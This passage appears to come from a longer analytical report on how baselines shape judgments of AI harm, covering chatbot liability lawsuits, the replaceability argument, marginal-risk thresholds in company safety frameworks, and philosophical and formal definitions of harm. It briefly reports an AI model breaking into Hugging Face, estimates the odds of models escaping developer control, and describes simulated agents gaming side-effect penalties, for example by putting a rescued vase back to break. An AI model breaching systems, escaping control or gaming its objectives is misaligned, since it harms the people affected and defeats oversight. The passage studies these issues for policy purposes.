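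Many of the cases against OpenAI are in California, which has a different rule. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there who shows that a product's design caused an injury can require the company to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Williamson, by contrast, would presume that a practice is efficient until a critic describes something better.

In the best-known early chatbot case, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to its chatbots, died by suicide in Florida. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed her claim of defective design to proceed. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, points out that a ruling at this stage doesn't decide whether the alleged facts are true. Rinkerman also reports that the judge found the app may count as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative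 AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The parties settled before any court had compared Character.AI with a safer design.

Later complaints are more specific about what the company could have done. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. If true, this is strong evidence that the alternative was feasible, because the company had already built much of it. It isn't conclusive, since recognising that someone is at risk may be harder than recognising a request for song lyrics, and stopping a conversation by mistake could leave a distressed person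 with nobody to talk to. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a lawsuit over the death of a man named Shamblin, which proposes ending conversations about self-harm and referring people in a crisis for help.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets adults name a trusted person the company may alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. Such a feature was therefore feasible in 2026, but not necessarily in 2025. American federal courts don't let lawyers use a later safety improvement like this to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. Lawyers may use it to prove that the improvement was feasible, if the company denies this.

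Other claims don't require an alternative design. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both defective design and failure to warn, and a company can add a warning without changing how its chatbot works. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI on the same day. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. A court can decide that by comparing the product with what OpenAI told people about it.

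The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. It defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, so an injured person doesn't have to describe a better design. It also states that a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" is already on sale or appears later. Without this rule, every improvement could make all earlier versions defective.

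The rule gives less protection to companies that run their products online. For an ordinary product, such as a toaster, courts consider the safety people could expect when it went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, as the company behind an online chatbot usually does, courts consider the safety people could expect when that control ends. The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but it must prove this for the whole period of its control. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

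Suppose a company launches a chatbot in January 2027 and releases a version in June that handles emergencies better. The June version doesn't by itself prove that the January version was defective. But if the company keeps offering the January version without a necessary safety update, someone the chatbot injures in August may have a good claim.

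## Does it matter that someone else would have deployed AI anyway?

A developer can defend a harmful release by arguing that a rival would soon have released something similar. The baseline in this replaceability argument is a world where only that developer held back, which is unilateral removal applied to a company instead of a user.

Suppose a new AI system makes people worse off by 12 units of welfare a month, and people use it or others like it for ten years. If a rival would have released an equivalent system three months later, the first developer's release causes a loss of only 36 units. But if neither company had released one, people would have avoided the whole loss of 1,440 units. The argument that someone else would have deployed AI anyway can therefore be correct about the first developer without showing that such systems are harmless.

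The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If the system had improved people's lives by 12 units a month, the first developer could take credit for only three months of improvement. A company that says its harms would have happened anyway can't consistently claim full credit for the cures its models find.

How soon a rival would catch up is partly a factual question. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He says these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of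 Chinese models. These gaps suggest that if one company withdrew, others would replace it within months. It could take longer if the followers have been copying the leader's methods, since they would have to work out the next step themselves.

The replacement could also be worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. In the example above, suppose the rival's system would have made people worse off by 15 units a month instead of 12. From the date the rival would have launched, the first developer's release leaves people 3 units a month better off than they would otherwise have been, provided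 they use it instead of the rival's system. If the rival launches anyway and people use both, the release may only add to the harm.

### Preemption and overdetermination

The replaceability argument relies on a weakness in the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. In cases of preemption, one act causes the damage, but something else would have caused it otherwise, as when a developer releases a harmful system while a rival has an equivalent one ready. In cases of overdetermination, more acts occur than were needed to cause the damage, as when two companies both release models that could help the same terrorist. In both cases, the account implies that no single act harmed anyone.

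*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives an example from industrial disease. A worker spends her career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can point out that she would have fallen ill even if it had protected her.

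The philosopher Neil Feit answers in *Plural Harm* (2015) that several events can together harm a person even if none of them does so alone. The worker would have been healthy if none of the mines had exposed her, so they harmed her together. Derek Parfit had suggested something similar in 1984, but he limited the group that does the harm to the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without such a restriction, we could count a florist as part of the group that harmed her, since she would also have been healthy if neither the mines nor the florist had ever opened.

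The restriction oddly implies that the five companies together are not a group that harmed the worker, even though each belongs to a smaller group that did. Protection at any four mines would have saved her, so there are five smallest groups, each leaving out a different company.

Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg argued in a reply to Feit that his version of plural harm fails, and they doubt that plural harm can solve either problem. Preemption does look difficult for it. If the rival never releases its system, there is no second release to group with the first. We could include the rival's readiness in the group, but then a company that released nothing would count as having helped to harm people.

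Each mining company could also agree that the group harmed the worker but deny that it did anything wrong itself. Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mining company liable, although no single company could have prevented the disease.

Whether someone else would have deployed AI anyway matters more for blaming developers than for judging the AI population. The no-advanced-AI baseline removes every advanced system at once, so the welfare effect measured against it includes harm that no single developer could have prevented.

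### Three developers

An example with invented numbers, from an online discussion of marginal risk, shows how far individual and joint effects can differ. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome. It has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents dangerous ones from arising later.

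With n developers, the risk of catastrophe is the chance that at least one of them builds such a system, multiplied by the 90% chance that it is unsafe:

risk = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Number of developers | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, because the other two would carry on. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28 points that would disappear if all three withdrew. Most of the risk exists even with only one developer, and none of the three figures includes that part.

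One way to share out the whole risk is a rule devised by the economist Lloyd Shapley, which averages what each developer adds over every order in which the three could have started work. Each developer's share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76 points, and the shares add up to the total. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but a developer's share doesn't show what would happen if that developer withdrew.

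The gap between individual and joint effects is large here because the risks are high. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, each would add about 0.88 points, and the three figures would sum to 2.65, close to the joint effect of 2.67. It is therefore fairly safe to add individual figures when a disaster is unlikely and one developer alone could cause it.

The example also assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, although real ones use similar technology. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the technology works for everyone and a 20% chance that it works for no one. The risk is then 72% with one, two or three developers, so each of the three could say that its withdrawal would change nothing. Competition can instead make an extra developer matter more. If developers succeed independently, but the third one's arrival makes everyone hurry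 and lowers the chance of a safe system from 15% to 10%, the risk is 81.6% with two developers and the third adds 7.68 points. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed will overlook the risk it adds by making them hurry.

### Marginal risk

AI companies increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, rather than total risk. The baseline might be what people can do without the model, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

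It makes sense to measure risk this way because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data on how likely they are, but a company can test whether people get further with a dangerous task when they have its model. Similar comparisons help with more ordinary uses of AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They often can't find out which decisions were correct, because the outcomes arrive late or never, but they can still compare the new system with the old one. European transport regulators have long used a similar principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

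Total risk can also mislead. Hackers attacked computers long before chatbots existed, so it would be wrong to blame AI for all their attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends that thresholds usually refer to marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as AI systems going rogue. A developer also needs to know what its own decision would change. If every attacker would switch to another model, a safeguard costs money and inconveniences honest users without protecting anybody.

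These reasons support subtracting a baseline, but they don't show which one to use. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers are inconsistent about which they use, and warn that with post-AI baselines every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

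Suppose twelve models come out one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk that exists when it appears. After all twelve, the risk is 1.1¹² ≈ 3.14 times its original level. A regulator that allowed each model to add up to 15% to the existing risk would approve all of them. If the regulator measured the increase from the original level, it would reject the second model, which would bring the total increase to 21%. Under the first rule, a developer could also get a large improvement approved by splitting it into several small releases.

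Percentages also hide how much more risk each new model adds than the last. If the original risk in the example was 1 in 1,000, the first model adds 0.1 in 1,000 and the twelfth adds almost 0.29 in 1,000. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. If the baseline includes a company's own earlier models, the company can also make its next model look safer by releasing a dangerous one now.

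*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most companies' safety policies compare new models with existing AI, and warns that this can "encourage a gradual normalization of intolerable risks". But a pre-AI baseline would be unfair as the only test of a single release. The twelfth developer in the example would appear to have raised the risk by 214%, although the eleven earlier models caused most of that increase. It is sensible to publish both figures, because the increase since before AI shows whether the situation is acceptable and the increase over existing models shows what this release contributes. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

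### What companies say about their rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous capabilities they look for in their models and how they will respond. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

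Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much justification. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI reasoned that a rival model without safeguards would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

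Google DeepMind argued that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Microsoft said it would consider what a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

Overdetermination is a problem for Meta's 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a terrorist through making a weapon. Without one model, the attack could still happen using the other, so Meta's test, read literally, would class neither as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

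### When lowering safeguards changes nothing

A company can conclude that weakening its safeguards would do no extra harm only if it knows that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Both are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether its own model had passed a danger threshold. Rivals may keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to assume those safeguards are weak.

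Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three, though they don't claim the list is complete:

- Criminals know about the rival's unprotected model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and someone can combine them. The other two are doubtful as well. A criminal may use the best-known chatbot without realising that an obscure one would be more helpful, and a downloadable model may be too hard for him to run.

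The argument that someone else would have deployed AI anyway mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose an unprotected chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 10 in every million users a year, and a protected one to 1 in every million. If a company with 10 million users drops its protection, its users suffer 100 cases a year instead of 10. If a competitor with 50 million users does the same, its users suffer 500 instead of 50. The first company's decision doesn't reduce the number of cases among the competitor's users, so its own 90 extra cases add to the total.

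Loss of control over AI systems is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance with one model. The risk could be even higher if escaped systems helped each other.

The argument is therefore strongest in narrow cases, such as dangerous instructions that any competent criminal can already get from an equally good and easily available model. Williams and colleagues also warn that when many companies reason this way, one careless company can set the standard for everyone, or a series of small reductions can add up without anybody noticing.

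### The wording in late 2026

Anthropic has changed its position considerably. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions because of a competitor, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic added the broader clause about rivals in October 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

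The version in force since July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it decides that the total risk from AI systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because its marginal contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

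These rules make the argument easier for outsiders to check, and Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling these risks unavoidable ignores part of the problem, since one company's releases can affect how quickly and carefully its rivals move.

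Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that its models are safe or no longer believed the lead was significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it would delay until its safeguards matched theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless rivals, where the replaceability argument is strongest, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The policy uses a pre-AI baseline in one place. To decide whether a model can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

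*Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which contains OpenAI's last published conditions, says the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, publicly admit the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still be only slightly more careful than the company that is.

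In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face and the company concluded that another might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing they need. A rival that skips such monitoring spends less on computing, which helps explain why companies want to be able to respond to one another. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in late September.

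Common rules would weaken the replaceability argument, because a developer that held back would no longer expect a rival to take its place. Anthropic writes that outside bodies overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that, even before such rules exist, a company can make some sacrifice without waiting for its competitors.

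### How the law chooses a baseline

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model such as those behind chatbots). The exclusion therefore covers a dangerous recipe that a chatbot repeats from a library book, but it doesn't cover a recipe that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot.

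This is a pre-AI baseline for information, so the developers of twelve successive models cannot excuse their models by pointing to one another's. It may become harder to apply as AI-generated text spreads across the web, because it is unclear whether a page written by a chatbot counts as a source other than a foundation model. The law also sets no maximum level of risk, so companies still choose most of their own thresholds and comparisons.

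The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, uses a post-AI baseline for one purpose. Signatories promise to protect their most powerful models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use the same reasoning to weaken safeguards against harmful behaviour. Using it to weaken safeguards against accidents would be a mistake, because a free model elsewhere does not protect the users of a company's own chatbot.

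A company that uses its rivals' behaviour to justify its own may also have trouble under ordinary liability law. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none, the company will struggle to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

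## Can a baseline be chosen without fixing the verdict in advance?

An AI company and its critics can each choose the baseline that gives the verdict they want. The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks that no baseline is the correct one, which would leave the two sides without a right answer to argue about. In his 2020 book *Morality by Degrees*, and again in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he argues that the basic moral facts about harm are all comparisons. In his view, an act can leave someone worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and there is no further fact about whether it harmed her.

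Norcross would keep the word "harm". On his account, "she harmed him" means that she left him worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. In an example that Eggleston recounts, Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half of an estate. Without a will he would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It can be true that the will harmed him in a conversation about his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him in a conversation about how he treated his father.

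Eggleston objects that people trying to avoid harming others, and courts deciding injury claims, need a definite answer to whether an act harmed someone. If Norcross is right, a person could correctly call an act harmful on Monday and correctly deny it on Tuesday, without learning anything new about the act. Eggleston thinks people would find this as odd as hearing that the act took place in Colorado according to Monday's conversation but not Tuesday's. Norcross replies that the word "polite" already works this way. Many people used to believe in one universal standard of politeness, but people now widely accept that the standard varies.

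Courts need definite answers, but they can get them by adopting a rule, whether or not there is a deeper fact to discover. Suppose Bob pays $500 for golf clubs that are worth $600 to him, and the shop never delivers them. He needs $500 to be as well off as if he had never dealt with the shop, and $600 to be as well off as if the shop had kept its promise. Contract law has a measure of damages for each baseline, and both give a definite answer. Similarly, California and other American states use different tests for a defective design. The need for an answer is a good reason to fix a baseline, but it isn't evidence that only one baseline is correct.

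### Doing nothing and not being there

Eggleston defends two ways of fixing the baseline for every conversation. We can ask how the person would have fared if the agent had done nothing, or if the agent had not been there at all.

Norcross tests both of Eggleston's baselines with a story about a hundred buttons. If nobody presses a button, a victim will suffer terrible agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, button 98 a little more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it completely. The agent presses 99. On either baseline, she has benefited the victim. Eggleston accepts this, adding that only a monster would choose 99. Norcross answers that, if so, we learn nothing about the morality of her choice by calling it a benefit, because we already knew how every button compared with the others.

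Eggleston's two baselines can also lead to different verdicts. Norcross adds a bystander who leaves when he sees the agent at the controls, but who would otherwise have pressed button 0. The agent has benefited the victim compared with doing nothing, but harmed him compared with not being there. An AI company could be in the same position. If it had stayed in business without releasing a chatbot, its customers might have had none, but if nobody had founded it, its engineers might have built a safer one elsewhere.

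Johansson and Risberg's *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* describes another problem with the "do nothing" baseline. Alexandra kicks Brianna, but also sings for her, which gives Brianna more pleasure than the kick gives her pain. If Alexandra had done nothing, Brianna would have missed the song and been worse off, so on this baseline the kick doesn't harm her. A company could use the same reasoning to excuse a dangerous feature by pointing to a popular one.

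### Baselines in formal definitions

Programmers who want a machine to avoid harm have to write the baseline down. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is how well things go for the person, and the average covers the outcomes the default action might have led to. Cases where the person would have done worse under the default count as zero, so one patient's gain can't offset another's loss.

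The main example is a disease from which half of patients recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive. But if the baseline is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have recovered without it but die from it.

The default doesn't have to be inaction. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, the natural default is that he doesn't get them, so she hasn't harmed him. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Richens and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medicine. By this measure, a passing stranger who leaves a patient untreated does no harm, but a doctor who does the same when guidelines require treatment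 1 harms the patient, even though the patient's chances are the same in both cases.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level and worse off than an alternative would have left her. In the paper's tipping example, American waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, a customer who leaves nothing doesn't harm the waiter, because the default is different, even though the act and its effects can be identical.

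The two groups criticise each other's baselines. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, calls it "highly problematic" to make no treatment the default, because doctors who treat nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that calling something the default doesn't mean it is the right thing to do.

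They also give a counterexample to the default level. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to him. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default must be above the level of someone who has been robbed. But Alice's decision also caused him to fall below that default, so her decision counts as harm too. By the same reasoning, a company that chose not to give away its fraud detector would harm every victim the detector could have protected.

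Both groups' definitions usefully require people to state the baseline openly, but neither group offers a general method for choosing it.

### Sushi and vases

Researchers on AI side effects have studied what happens when a machine acts on a badly chosen baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider software agents that earn a reward for a task but lose some of it for disturbing their surroundings. At each step an agent gets

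task reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

where β sets how much disturbances matter.

One possible baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent judged against that state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it.

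Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break, this baseline causes a problem. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting its reward, and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

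Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline they call stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. The agent is then penalised for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. The comparison also has to project the results of acting and of doing nothing into the future, because some damage appears only later, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline but penalises only changes for the worse.

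A government that judged AI companies by how little had changed since 2022 would repeat the sushi mistake, because companies would gain by blocking changes that people wanted and that AI had not caused. The vase problem applies less well here, because it arises when improvements are penalized along with damage, whereas a welfare measure counts improvements as gains. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related distinction between baselines used to limit how much an agent changes its environment and baselines used to measure how well it performs. If stepwise inaction were used to judge a society's AI, the baseline would move with every step, so many small losses could add up unnoticed, as they can when companies compare each new model with the last.

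### Three treatments in a circle

A moving baseline can also produce contradictory advice. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with three invented options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill.

| Option | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 are cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
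| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 are cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis |

From best to worst, the outcomes are a cure without side effects, a cure with side effects, latent tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, and death. Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment if it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off, compared with the current one.

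| Change | Patients worse off | Patients better off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 33% to 50% | 50% to 67% |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 33% to 50% | 50% to 67% |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 67% to 83% | 17% to 33% |

The figures are ranges because no trial can show how the same patient would have done on two treatments. But whatever the true figures are within those ranges, the doctors move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment, so under the same rule the doctors then return to no treatment, where they started.

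The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts the same as escaping some nausea. Expected utility gives each outcome a number for how good it is and averages the numbers for each treatment. Every treatment then has a single score, so ranking them by score can't produce a circle.

The ranking still depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 10, 9, 5, 4, 3 and 0, from best to worst, strong antibiotics score 6, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they are worth 10, 9, 8, 5, 1 and 0, the scores become 5, 5.8 and 6.7, which reverses the order. Sawant and Stensrud show that suitable values can produce any order of the three options. People who disagree about how bad drug resistance is will therefore disagree about the treatments, but each of them will be consistent.

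Keeping the baseline fixed would also remove the circularity. If doctors always compared outcomes with those of no treatment, strong antibiotics would harm at most half of patients and weak ones would harm at least two thirds. But a doctor who cared only about avoiding harm would then never treat anyone.

### Choosing without a baseline

Someone who only wants to choose the option with the highest welfare doesn't need a baseline. For any two options A and B,

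W(A) − W(baseline) > W(B) − W(baseline) exactly when W(A) > W(B)

because the same number is subtracted from both sides. In the collaboration game with mild model collapse, for example, free use of AI is beneficial compared with no AI and harmful compared with the forecast, but on either baseline it ranks above both the costly cap and no AI.

Ranking options from best to worst doesn't require a baseline, but calling one harmful or beneficial does, because the ranking doesn't show where harm ends and benefit begins. A planner might not need these labels, but a court needs them to decide whether to award damages, and a regulator needs them to decide whether a product exceeds a limit on harm.

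The baseline also affects which option people choose if they give losses more weight than gains, as the maxim "first, do no harm" suggests. Richens and colleagues model this by subtracting an extra penalty for harm from expected utility. Their two example treatments save equally many patients. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 is better because it harms nobody. If treatment 2 is the usual practice and becomes the default, treatment 1 does harm and treatment 2 does none, because by their model's figures 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 but survive on treatment 2. The doctor would then choose treatment 2, although no patient's prospects have changed. A government that gives extra weight to the harms of AI has the same problem and can't avoid choosing a baseline.

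### Does the purpose settle it?

A natural proposal is to let the baseline depend on why someone is asking. Thieme defends a similar idea in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, arguing that situations raise particular questions about a person's interests and that only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. Different purposes for evaluating AI deployment suggest different baselines.

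| Purpose | Question | Suggested baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | What has this person wrongly lost? | Her life without the wrong |
| Blame | What should this developer have done, given what it knew? | The developer's own best feasible option |
| Regulation | What would this rule change? | A forecast without the rule |
| Design | Which version serves people better? | Another version of the same system |
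| Forecasting | How will life differ from what people planned for? | The trend before deployment |

Many arguments about AI remain unresolved because people are asking different questions. For example, a worker who wants compensation for a lost job and an engineer who wants to improve the software can both reach the right answer to their own question.

But a purpose often leaves more than one baseline open. Suppose a company trains a model on a novelist's books without permission. A court deciding her compensation could compare her situation with one where the company never used the books, or with one where it paid for a licence. The second baseline could entitle her to a large payment even if the model hasn't cost her any sales. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) raises a similar difficulty in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, where he finds Norcross's "appropriate alternative"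 hard to specify. Norcross accepts that people in the same conversation may have different standards. Two observers can agree that someone rescued seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten at greater risk, but disagree about whether she should have saved ten.

Purposes can also conflict. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that examines brain scans and is more accurate overall than human doctors, but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. His family compares this with what would have happened if a human doctor had read the scan, since the doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant.

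Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients with operable tumours, the system would miss 50 and doctors would miss 80, including 30 whom both would miss. The system would then miss 20 patients whom doctors would have saved, and save 50 whom doctors would have missed. If every missed tumour is fatal, a regulator should approve the system, because 30 fewer patients would die.

For compensation, the family's baseline seems fairer, since it is no comfort to them that the system saved somebody else. But if courts use that baseline, the hospital pays for 20 deaths when it uses the system. If the hospital goes back to doctors and courts treat their judgment as the normal standard, it pays for none, although 30 more people die. That baseline therefore gives the hospital a financial reason to choose the worse policy. A public fund could compensate the 20 families without penalising the hospital, but somebody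 would have to identify them. Asking doctors to look at the scans again might not settle which families qualify, because a tumour is easier to see when you already know it is there.

### What American regulators do

The White House budget office's Circular A-4 is guidance for US federal agencies on estimating the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Under this guidance, the baseline should be the agency's best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action". This need not look like the present, because markets change, other rules take effect, and companies may or may not obey existing rules.

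For a rule about chatbots, the baseline would be a future with chatbots but without the rule. An agency can then find that the rule would help people without deciding whether they would be better off if nobody had invented chatbots.

When more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice makes a significant difference, the circular tells agencies to consider using several, and to discuss how reasonable each is and identify its main uncertainties. Its example is a 1998 rule on the disposal of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency compared the new rule with both a literal reading of its 1979 rule and the way it had been enforcing that rule. The difference was large because changes in enforcement had already cut the cost of the programme by more than $500 million a year.

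The circular also requires agencies to measure costs and benefits against the same baseline. This would rule out a common way of making AI look good, which is to compare its benefits with a world without AI but its risks with those of models that rivals already sell.

These instructions date from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced them in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, so agencies again follow the 2003 text.

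### Tests to apply before the result is known

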